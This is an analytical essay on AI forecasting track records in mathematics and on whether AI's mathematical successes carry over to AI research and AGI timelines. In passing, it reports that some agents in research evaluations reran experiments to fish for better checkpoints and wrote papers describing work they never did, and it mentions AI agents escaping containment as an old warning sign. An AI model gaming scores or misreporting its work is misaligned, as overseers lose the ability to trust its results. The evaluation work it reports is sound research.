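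We should expect some striking forecasts to come true even if no forecaster has any skill. If 50 commentators each made an independent forecast with a 5% chance of coming true, there would be a 92% chance of at least one success, and people would quote that one a year later. This is a good reason to be careful about crediting Schmidt with skill. In this small sample, he was right about mathematics and wrong about jobs, and his forecasts about both came from the same general expectation that AI would advance very fast.

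*Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, by Jacob Hilton, explicitly predicted that pattern, forecasting the order of events rather than a date. To meet his standard for "vastly superhuman", an AI would have to produce, within a couple of hours, a formal proof or disproof of anything that a human mathematician could have settled in about ten years. Nobody has shown that AI can do that, but the order he predicted has held so far.

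### Compared with the olympiad

The two groups from the 2022 tournament can be compared on both kinds of mathematics, though their members differed each time. The table below assumes that the Clay Institute accepts a solution in time for the 2030 deadline. The Manifold and Metaculus questions close a year earlier, at the end of 2029.

| Forecasters | Olympiad gold by 2025 | Log score | Millennium problem by 2030 | Log score |
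|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | −5.44 | 20.5% | −2.29 |
| Experts | 8.6% | −3.54 | 20.4% | −2.29 |
| Manifold traders | 40% (early 2022) | −1.32 | 31% or 55% | −1.69 or −0.86 |
| Metaculus users | – | – | 26.8% | −1.90 |

Superforecasters seem to have improved by more than three bits, but much of that comes from the longer deadline. Their LEAP forecasts covered more than five years, and AI needed only one. The forecasts for 2027 are a fairer comparison because they covered a little over two years, against about three for the olympiad. The experts' 10% for 2027 would score −3.32 if Navier–Stokes counted, only slightly better than their predecessors' −3.54 on the olympiad, despite three years of watching AI beat forecasts. The two-year rule explains some of the error.

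Experts led superforecasters by 1.9 bits on the olympiad question but trail them by less than 0.01 bits on the Millennium question, so the Millennium result gives no reason to trust either group more than the other. Individual experts differed much more. A quarter of them gave a probability of at least 50% for 2030 and another quarter gave 10% or less, so any member of the first quarter is at least log₂(0.5 / 0.1), or 2.3 bits, apart from any member of the second.

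## Whether being right about mathematics makes a forecaster more credible on AGI

Most people who compare forecasters' records on mathematics want to know whom to believe about AGI. The argument that connects the two goes like this:

1. One group gave AI's mathematical milestones a higher probability than another group did.
2. It did so because it understood AI progress better, and not through luck or a habit of expecting everything early.
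3. The same understanding produced its AGI timeline.
4. So its timeline deserves more weight than the other group's.

The XPT forecasts fit the start of this argument, since domain experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of olympiad gold and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Forecasts about the Millennium problems don't fit, because LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave almost identical forecasts for 2030. Credit for the olympiad forecast also belongs to the few experts who entered the tournament, not to AI researchers in general, whose median date for solving such a problem was about 2054.

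Before the olympiad result, people used the same kind of argument to favour superforecasters. In 2023 *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* chose superforecasters' estimates of the risk of a biological catastrophe over domain experts', partly because of the superforecasters' track record, while admitting that the evidence was scant. In one comparison, superforecasters had been better than academics at estimating the range in which the effects of development programmes would fall. That task is very different from forecasting a century of pandemics. The olympiad is much more closely related to AGI than development programmes are to pandemics, so anyone who accepted the argument in 2023 should now give the experts some credit on AI.

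### A habit of predicting early

A forecaster who always expects AI to advance quickly will beat cautious forecasters whenever it does, even if they know nothing about AI. If someone in 2022 had simply doubled the superforecasters' probabilities for the XPT's four AI tests, they would have given olympiad gold 4.6% and beaten the superforecasters by one bit on each test. The experts beat the superforecasters by six bits in total if we simply add up the four tests, so doubling the probabilities would have produced two thirds of the experts' lead.

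The habit costs very little when the event doesn't happen. Without a gold medal, a forecast of 4.6% would have scored only

log₂(0.977 / 0.954) ≈ 0.03 bits

worse than one of 2.3%. One success therefore pays for about 29 failures. If events of this kind really happened 2.3% of the time, or once in 43 tries, the doubler would slowly lose, but nobody could detect that from four questions.

To tell whether forecasters understood the subject or habitually expect fast progress, we have to look at what the same people predicted about things that went slowly. The XPT's climate specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did and were further off. This is a reason for caution, although they were different people from the AI experts.

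AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, of which five had outcomes by September. The prediction of olympiad gold was the only success. The failures included predictions that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so one in five is probably a worse rate than serious forecasters achieve. Still, the record shows that judging people who expect fast progress by the olympiad alone would be misleading.

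Some of them have done much better than a habit of predicting everything early would explain. Todd found that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18 months. The scenario *AI 2027* was also slightly too fast on most of its numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in February 2026 that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of taking place within 2027. But the scenario underestimated revenue, which people who expected everything early regardless of the evidence would not have done. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

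Luck is also a poor explanation for the forecasts of slow progress, because their errors were in the same direction. Superforecasters and most other LEAP participants underestimated AI on FrontierMath and on programming problems. They also underestimated it outside benchmarks. According to Todd, most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

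These errors probably all happened because AI as a whole advanced faster than most people expected. As with the XPT's four AI tests, the shared cause makes them weaker evidence of who is skilled. But it also makes them more relevant to AGI, because a mistake about the general pace of AI affects a forecaster's AGI timeline, unlike a mistake about, say, how hard olympiad geometry is for computers.

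Most forecasters were right, however, to expect AI to have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. A person with a long timeline could reasonably reply that these effects are at least as relevant to AGI as scores on FrontierMath.

### Whether accurate forecasters agree about the long run

If short-range accuracy showed whom to trust about the distant future, we might expect accurate forecasters to share some long-range views. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the XPT, looked for such a pattern in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions with known outcomes and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

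This is the main evidence against the argument, but it is weaker than it sounds. Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, so a participant's score depended heavily on subjects such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. The long-range estimates were about risk rather than AGI dates, and someone can expect AGI in 2030 and also expect it to be harmless. The main groups also differed little in overall accuracy, and when scores are that close, chance can easily hide a real relationship. The finding therefore shows that general accuracy in the XPT is not a guide to whose view of long-run risk to believe, but accuracy about AI could still be a guide to whose AGI date to believe.

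AI Digest's survey of benchmark forecasts was closer to the right test, and its respondents with short timelines were no more accurate about the end of 2025 than the others. The result might well be different for 2026, since FrontierMath scores rose far above almost everyone's forecasts. It would be much more useful to check whether the LEAP participants who were most accurate about AI benchmarks also forecast earlier dates for AGI than to compare the medians of two large groups, because people within each group disagree widely.

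There are general reasons to expect accuracy about mathematics to be only modestly related to accuracy about AGI. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI system that makes forecasts, notes that superforecasters' skill in one domain doesn't necessarily transfer to others, and that specialists often forecast poorly even in their own field. Skill may not transfer even within mathematics. Todd was more optimistic than most of LEAP's panel about FrontierMath but less optimistic than its median expert about the Millennium problems.

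The argument also assumes that each group's understanding produces a definite AGI timeline, but the XPT's participants often didn't have one. In the survey after the tournament, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, by the end of 2072. Among experts, the figures were about 36% and 61%. Two extra years can't explain gaps that large. Hadshar also reports that in this survey the median superforecaster gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance and the median domain expert gave it 20%. In the tournament, both groups had given much higher probabilities that Nick Bostrom would affirm AGI's existence by 2050, even though that date is twenty years earlier. The survey defined AGI more strictly, as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or something equally transformative, and more people answered it, but it is still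 hard to believe that all these numbers come from a single, well-worked-out picture of AI.

People who disagree about AI don't expect short-range results to bring them much closer together. In the study of 22 people with opposing views that Ezra Karger described, the two sides were roughly 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an AI catastrophe. They looked for questions with early answers that might resolve the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* estimates that one of the best they found would close the gap by about one point. Stubbornness may partly explain this, but the small change also suggests that the two sides disagree mainly about what happens after AI becomes very capable, which an early test of its abilities can't show.

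### How far reweighting can move an AGI forecast

Suppose we accept the whole argument despite these doubts. We can see how much difference it makes from the XPT's question about whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Someone who trusts the two groups equally would average them and get 5%.

The experts gave olympiad gold 3.7 times the superforecasters' probability, so after the gold medal they should have 3.7 times the weight. That is 3.7 / 4.7, or about 79% of the total, and the combined forecast becomes

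0.79 × 9% + 0.21 × 1% ≈ 7.3%.

The table repeats the calculation with other weights and with the two groups' forecasts for 2050, which were 20.5% and 46%.

| Experts' weight relative to superforecasters' | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5.0% | 33.3% |
| 3.7 to 1 (olympiad alone) | 7.3% | 40.6% |
| 5 to 1 (four AI tests, allowing for their overlap) | 7.7% | 41.8% |
| 65 to 1 (four AI tests, treated as independent) | 8.9% | 45.6% |
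| Experts only | 9.0% | 46.0% |

Treating the four tests as independent is a serious mistake, but here it raises the forecast for 2030 by little more than a percentage point compared with the more careful 5 to 1. The forecast is a weighted average, which cannot lie outside the numbers that go into it, so even a thousand correct forecasts by the experts could not raise it above 9%.

The choice of experts matters much more than the choice of weights. Only five AI specialists answered the question about Bostrom. The median among all the XPT's experts who answered it, between 12 and 15 people, was 3%. With that figure, equal weights give 2%, and no weighting can give more than 3%. The standard deviation of the five specialists' forecasts also roughly tripled during the tournament. Replacing one or two of them could easily have produced a very different median.

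Anyone who wants to change their forecast by more than this has to argue from the mathematical results themselves. Christiano, for example, judged in advance that a gold medal would be about one bit of evidence that transformative AI would arrive by 2040. If it were also one bit of evidence for AGI by 2030, it would double the odds from 1:19 to 2:19 and raise a 5% forecast to 9.5%, a larger change than the experts' whole record could justify.

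A full calculation uses both kinds of evidence without counting the gold medal twice. We weight each group by how likely it thought gold was, then average the groups' forecasts of AGI *given* a gold medal instead of their original forecasts. Nobody asked the XPT's participants for these conditional forecasts, so we have to guess them. If gold would have doubled each group's odds on AGI, the superforecasters' 1% would become 2% and the experts' 9% would become 16.5%. With weights of 3.7 to 1 in the experts' favor, the average is 13.4%. If gold would not have changed either group's forecast, the average is 7.3%, as before.

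The original forecasts are compatible with far bigger updates. Suppose a superforecaster gave both median answers, a 2.3% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 and a 1% chance of AGI by 2030, and thought AGI could arrive by 2030 only if AI had won gold by 2025. On hearing about the gold medal, this person should have raised the chance of AGI to 1 / 2.3, or 43%. The experts evidently didn't see gold as a requirement, because their median for AGI by 2030 was slightly higher than their median for gold by 2025. The size of the update therefore depends almost entirely on how closely success in mathematics is tied to everything else AGI requires, which the forecasters' scores don't measure.

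### What the same groups forecast in 2026

A more basic problem with reweighting forecasts from 2022 is that the groups have since changed their minds. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed LEAP's participants in April and May 2026, the median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. On the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2039 and a 75% chance by the end of 2065.

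Superforecasters now have the earlier date, so by the same arithmetic as before, giving experts more weight for their olympiad forecasts would make the combined timeline longer. Weighting the two medians equally gives a date in mid-2048, and giving the experts 3.7 times the weight moves it about a year later.

The reversal extends to forecasts of AI risk. In the next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62%. LEAP's experts are also a different and much larger group than the XPT's. "Sceptical superforecasters and worried experts" is therefore no longer a good description of either group, and it's unclear which of today's forecasters should be trusted more because of accurate forecasts made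 in 2022.

LEAP also found that superforecasters raised their forecasts more than experts did. Participants rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average expected level rose by 0.39 among superforecasters and by 0.20 among experts. We would hope to see this from a group that had been too slow and was correcting itself. But the survey doesn't show how much of the change was due to mathematics, and about three quarters of participants changed their forecasts by at most one level.

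The same survey helps explain why both groups' timelines are still long. Participants forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030. Each group therefore expects about 20 years to pass between AI reliably doing a day's programming and AI outperforming good professionals in every desk job, and this gap accounts for most of the length of their timelines. AI's results in mathematics show how fast it masters well-defined problems, where both groups already expect rapid progress, but they provide little evidence about the groups' reasons for expecting the rest to take 20 years.

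The survey closed nine days before OpenAI announced the unit distance proof, so its medians of 2047 and 2050 don't reflect any of the famous conjectures AI settled in 2026. We don't yet know how far those results would move the medians.

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, has updated its timelines since then, but apparently for other reasons. Its forecasts during 2026 show what moved them:

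- In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that point an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The reasons they listed were about progress in coding.
- In mid-August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. By then AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture and got a perfect score at the olympiad. Their new methods relied on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.
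- In November, Lifland and colleagues moved to expecting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance before 2029. They attributed the change to an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up was due to AI.

The November update came after Navier–Stokes and OpenAI's release of 372 results, so mathematics may have had some influence on it. But these forecasters relied on other evidence, even though they had good reason to cite the mathematical results in support of their view. That seems sensible, because a measurement of how much AI already speeds up AI research is more relevant than a theorem to when AI will automate that research. This is true even though METR's estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3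 to 3 times the historical rate.

Metaculus users even moved their AGI forecasts later for a while. In February 2026 they gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. According to 80,000 Hours, both dates were two years later than they had been a year before, although AI had since reached a gold-medal score at the mathematics olympiad. Metaculus's definition of AGI includes general robotic abilities, which have lagged behind, so the olympiad result may have seemed irrelevant. The forecast also predates AI's results on the famous conjectures.

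We should soon be able to check at least one insider forecast of AGI directly, without inferring anything from mathematics. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI", its term for something close to AGI, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes a more precise definition and puts the chance of AI meeting it by then at about 6%. By spring we should be able to score both forecasts.

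## Whether success in mathematics shows that AI will soon do other work

Giving more weight to the forecasters who did well on mathematics changes an AGI forecast by only a few percentage points. Any larger change has to come from the mathematical results themselves, and its size depends on what AI needed to produce them. If AI needed general reasoning ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis, that ability should soon be useful in chemistry, law and AI research. But if it needed a huge number of attempts and a quick, reliable way to recognise the right one, the proof is much weaker evidence about work that can't be checked that way.

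### General models and old warning signs

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess, so its victory showed little about other work. The mathematical results of 2026 came mostly from general language models. People who used GPT-5.4 Pro on open problems could use the same model to write code or draft a letter. Claude, which Alpöge used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, also finds security flaws in software. METR's August 2026 note *How much has discovery accelerated?* quotes Anthropic's account of how engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview, a version of Claude, to look for flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

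AI also improved quickly across different fields of mathematics. In late 2025 Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that the models were good at proving inequalities but "just not that good" at algebraic geometry and number theory. Given a statement in algebraic geometry, they mostly searched the literature for something similar and added a step or two. A year later OpenAI released major results in number theory, and Xiaolei Wu told Proofs and Prompts that the release also covered almost all the major open problems in group theory, Wu's own field. Wu had expected this to take about another year. AI's weak subjects in 2025 were therefore a poor guide to its weak subjects in 2026, and its current weaknesses outside mathematics may change just as quickly.

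Litt also said in that interview that mathematics wasn't special, because models' inability to do six-month tasks limited them in every kind of work. If he was right, AI's success with famous conjectures suggests that models are overcoming this limitation in other work too. But he later said that models make up for the human skills they lack with superhuman ones, so they may have succeeded in mathematics without overcoming the limitation, in a way that won't work in other fields.

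The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson argues that what sceptics used to say is a reason to update a lot now. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), a blog post from the week after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, he recalls that 20 years ago he and his colleagues thought it wildly implausible that a superintelligence would take over the world without warning. They said the time to panic would be when people saw AI agents escape containment and conspire to hack websites, and saw AI solve major mathematical problems, perhaps even the Millennium problems. Aaronson thinks his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have agreed in 2006. Now that these signs have appeared, he has no patience with people who reply that they never doubted AI could do such things and then name a new sign to wait for.

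His complaint is fair, but a warning sign is weaker evidence the more likely it is to appear without the event it warns of. Suppose someone gives an AI takeoff in the next decade a 10% chance and is certain that, if it happens, AI will solve a Millennium problem first. If they think AI would have a 5% chance of solving one even if no takeoff followed, a solution multiplies the odds of a takeoff by 20 and raises their forecast to 69%. If they think that chance is 50%, the odds only double and the forecast rises to 18%.

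In 2006 most people would probably have chosen something near 5%, because they assumed that such a problem required the all-round intelligence of a great mathematician. Someone who had since seen AI master one hard task after another without becoming good at everything could reasonably have chosen a higher figure. For that person a small update is consistent, provided they held that view before the results arrived. Jacob Hilton held it beforehand, since he predicted that superhuman AI mathematics would come well before broad automation. Most people who now say that mathematics was bound to be easy for AI made no such prediction.

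### What makes mathematics unusual

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the best-known recent argument for a small update. They consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, so they are not the kind of sceptics Aaronson has in mind. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended tasks.

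Easy verification helps at every stage. During training, a company can set a model millions of problems and reward correct answers without paying anyone to judge them. During a search, the model can discard failed attempts. Afterwards, other people can trust the result. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations that support Lean endorsed Alpöge's proof the day after he announced it. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean community's statement that it had "full confidence" in the proof. By contrast, nobody could establish in a day that a new drug was safe.

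Failure also does unusually little harm in mathematics. OpenAI fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried in October, and this was a major success because the failed attempts wasted only computing time. A company couldn't use an AI accountant that got only 6% of the accounts right.

Even within mathematics, solving stated problems is only part of the job. Litt thought the models' best work covered only a sliver of the job, but added that this might change within a year. Nicholas Williams, another mathematician who responded to OpenAI's October release, pointed out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures are. People had already done this for the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes, and had stated both problems precisely.

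Models seem to be weak at choosing questions in other fields too. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI's proposals in political economy with the published work of one leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Anthropic tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Its Fable 5 model agreed with the researchers in 60% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. The test has just 92 comparisons, but its result is consistent with the other evidence.

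This weakness would matter less if people kept choosing the questions. One researcher who could hand a thousand well-chosen questions to AI agents would still get far more done than today. The weakness is therefore a better argument against AI replacing researchers entirely than against AI greatly speeding up their work.

### What the proofs owed to formal checking

A strong, testable version of the verification argument is that AI finds proofs by generating candidate formal proofs until the proof checker Lean accepts one, so its success depends on a tool that most fields lack.

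| Result | How AI worked | Role of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof at the 2024 olympiad | Wrote proofs in Lean | Checked candidates during the search |
| OpenAI and Google at the 2025 olympiad | Wrote proofs in ordinary language | None; people graded the proofs |
| Erdős Problem 728, January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro responded to prompts | Another AI tool checked the proof afterwards |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | About 10,000 agents exchanged messages | Another model wrote the Lean version afterwards, in 17 hours |
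| OpenAI's October 2026 release | Mostly one agent with one prompt | Had checked complete proofs for 42% of the problems after four days |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Alpöge guided Claude | The only published form of the proof; its role in the search is unclear |

The strong version fits AlphaProof but not most of the later results. More than half of the October problems still had no complete formal proof four days after the release, so the model can't have used Lean to verify its full solutions to them. The Navier–Stokes agents may have used Lean for individual steps, but the full formal version came later.

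The Riemann proof is the hardest to classify. According to MoveTheNeedle.news's summary of his account, Alpöge had Claude start with an easier setting and then steered it towards another where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. This sounds more like a conversation between mathematicians than a blind search through formal proofs. But a proof of 17 million lines would have been almost impossible to trust without Lean, so formal checking may have mattered more here than in any of the other famous results.

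A weaker version of the verification argument, that models learned to reason by *training* on checkable problems, is still plausible. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that models had memorised nearly every known fact but, as far as he knew, had not made any discoveries. METR's note suggests that discoveries may have followed because companies moved from training models on human-written text to training them on attempts that a computer could check. Outsiders cannot confirm this because the companies publish too little about their training.

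Even the weaker version, if true, is partly an argument for transfer. A computer can check a numerical answer, but it can't directly check a proof in ordinary language. Either practice on numerical answers also taught the models to write good proofs, which would be an example of transfer, or the companies found a way to reward good proofs without an automatic check, which they could try on other work.

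A model can find gaps in its own proof by rereading it, because everything that determines whether a proof is correct is on the page. No training method can give other subjects this advantage. For example, a model can't find out whether a drug works by rereading its proposal for the drug.

### How well AI does research on AI

Transfer from mathematics to AI research matters most for timelines, because an AI that could do this research might speed up its own development. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for such transfer. It tests how well models choose experiments and interpret the results.

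The benchmark has eight tasks, such as selecting data for training a language model. The model being tested describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carries it out on a single high-end chip. The model then studies the results and proposes another experiment, repeating this for up to 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2.

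Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), compared with 0.03 for GPT-4, a model from 2023. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14 months. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, while an expert cost $9,123.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick, clear scores. On four of the tasks they also hid the scoring method, which cut the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the model, because the human experts had known how their work would be scored. If hiding the scoring method really does halve a model's efficiency, and efficiency doubles every three months, AI would be only about three months behind on messy problems. That is a strong argument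 against expecting the gap between clear and messy tasks to last for decades, though it assumes that progress is equally fast on both.

Another measure from the same experiment supports the sceptics' view. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how long they took, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. AI is getting much faster at reaching results that experts can reach, but its progress beyond those results is slower.

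Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions and found no newly invented component in any of them. None of the human experts' submissions had one either, which makes this weaker evidence that the models can't invent. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

They then put their three-month trend into the AI Futures Project's timeline model, which moved its median date for superintelligence about 19 months earlier, from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend on small, tidy tasks also holds in the companies' own research. Even so, it shows how much a single direct measurement of research skill can change a forecast.

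Agents do much worse when they have to carry out a whole research project.

| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Choose experiments that improve a known score | 2.3 times the best expert's efficiency |
| InnovationEval | Invent a training method as good as a recent human one | At most 15% of the human method's gains |
| Shadow evaluations | Answer the research question of an unpublished AI paper | Scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 |
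| Into the Unknown | Write a follow-up to a scientist's own paper | 0 of 135 papers met all the conditions |

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) introduced InnovationEval, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method. The target was a method that people had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol apparently copied older methods, and achieved 15% of the target method's gains once Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training. Fable 5 achieved none of the gains. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

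*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports shadow evaluations in which an agent had six days and $3,000 worth of model use to answer the main question of an unpublished paper. The researchers who wrote that paper then reviewed the agent's paper. In both trials the agent did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the question. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and answered criticism by adding caveats, where a good researcher would have redesigned the study. It also left more than half of its budget unspent. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but it is hard to attribute such low scores to bias.

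*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) tested nine agents on fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied the research directions and the conditions a good paper had to meet. Failing a paper for missing a single condition is a strict standard, but 114 of the agents' 135 papers also failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

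These failures suggest a more specific reason why mathematical skill might not carry over. A mathematical argument is either valid or not, however many times it is checked, but experimental results vary by chance, and researchers have to avoid mistaking that variation for a real effect. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed the same weakness on TasteVal. The best human experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, while the Fable 5.1 model rarely repeated an experiment.

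They also show that dividing tasks into verifiable and open-ended ones, with a "chasm" between them, is too simple. A computer can score InnovationEval's results, yet the agents failed badly. A clear score seems to help AI much more when many small improvements add up than when the task needs one new idea. But mathematicians identified completely new constructions in some of OpenAI's proofs, so a general inability to have new ideas can't explain the agents' failure.

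The negative results may not last. The main shadow evaluations used Opus 4.8, whose TasteVal multiplier was only 0.84, barely a third of Opus 5.5's. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed in a repeat of one trial, but it is older than the models behind the autumn's mathematical results. Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast". But they also tested newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training, and even these couldn't match its results.

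OpenAI's figures point to a similar gap. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours and fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs OpenAI's models. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October, but in November it still said that humans were "central" to AI development.

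### Where discovery has sped up

Benchmarks measure what AI can do under test conditions. In its note, METR instead uses public records from several fields to examine whether people and AI together are discovering things faster. The table gives the note's part-year counts of security flaws as yearly rates.

| What people or AI found | 2025 | 2026 | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in cURL, a data-transfer program | 9 | 36 by 24 June | About 8 times |
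| Flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | About 11 times |
| Flaws in the Firefox browser | 210 | 342 by 4 August | About 2.8 times |
| New combinatorics papers per month | 368 | 743 in July | About 2 times |
| Improvements to the chess program Stockfish | About 50 rating points a year on average | No clear change | None |

Software security is the best evidence that AI can make discoveries outside mathematics. The number of flaws found somewhat overstates the importance of these discoveries, since the number that attackers exploit has grown much more slowly. Similarly, an increase in published papers doesn't necessarily mean that more is being discovered.

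METR looked at seven long-running optimisation efforts, including chess programs, data compression and the training of small language models, and found no clear acceleration in any of them. This is surprising because a computer can check an improvement in most of these cases as easily as Lean checks a proof. If easy checking were enough for rapid progress, these efforts should have sped up this year.

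METR suggests several explanations. People may have spent far more money on finding security flaws, some problems may be harder for language models, and AI companies may be keeping their best improvements secret. Secrecy is especially plausible for AI training methods, where companies have the most to gain from it, but it can't explain Stockfish, which anyone can improve. Or perhaps people had already found most of the easy improvements.

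The note may also have been written too early. In August it described the acceleration in mathematics as only moderate and listed six Millennium problems as unsolved. AI had settled two of them by the end of November. The optimisation records could change just as suddenly, so they are a reason for caution about transfer but not strong evidence against it.

### Testing, institutions and the economy

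When AI speeds up one stage of research, the next can become the bottleneck, as mathematicians are already finding. Henry Wilton, who works on several of the problems in OpenAI's October release, expects going through all the proofs to take months. A year earlier, Litt described a milder version of this problem. In two months he counted 12 or 13 new papers on the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, and all but one were nonsense. Spotting such papers used to take him seconds, but by then it took minutes.

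Lean can relieve this bottleneck in mathematics, but medicine has nothing like it. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of drug development, where AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They want researchers to ask whether computer simulations or better regulation could shorten this delay.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the broader argument that a technology affects society when people use it, not when somebody invents it, and that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI. For example, an AI can't remove a licensing requirement or a hospital's liability by improving its own design. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, introduced this view and argued that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of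 AI lags decades behind its invention.

The economic evidence so far is consistent with this view, since AI has had no large effect on employment or growth, as most forecasters expected. OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion in annualised revenue in July, which is only about a thousandth of the world's economic output.

This is weaker evidence for long AGI timelines than it first appears. Most definitions of AGI are about what AI can do, and an AI could outperform good professionals at nearly every desk job while most employers were still deciding whether to buy it. Many people with short timelines also expect AI to transform AI research before the wider economy. Like people with long timelines, they wouldn't have predicted a visible effect on growth by 2026, so its absence is little evidence for either view.

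### What would change people's minds

The best answer to Aaronson's complaint about moving thresholds is to name new ones before AI reaches them.

People who expect success in mathematics to carry over should become less confident if AI keeps solving famous conjectures while making little progress elsewhere. For instance, researchers who ask agents their own unpublished questions might still be rejecting the answers at the end of 2027, OpenAI's agents might still be failing half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks, or final scores on TasteVal might still be doubling only every 14 or 15 months. A few bad results in the next six months would be much weaker evidence, since AI went from poor to excellent at number theory in about a year.

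Those who think mathematics is a special case should change their minds if AI succeeds at work that is slow to judge and has noisy results. For example, an agent might write a paper that passes a shadow evaluation, or invent a training method as good as the one in InnovationEval without having seen it. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with stronger models, and Owen and Bye plan to expand theirs, so this evidence could arrive soon. It would be even more persuasive if models regularly chose better research questions than leading scientists, because researchers have found that models are weak at this in several fields.

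Only evidence about how people use AI, not tests of its ability, could refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about institutions, which they apply even to an AI that improves itself. Such evidence would include hospitals and courts handing over important decisions to AI within a year or two of it becoming good enough to make them, or new drugs reaching patients in a small fraction of the usual time.

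## Writing a mathematics question that would separate the rival timelines

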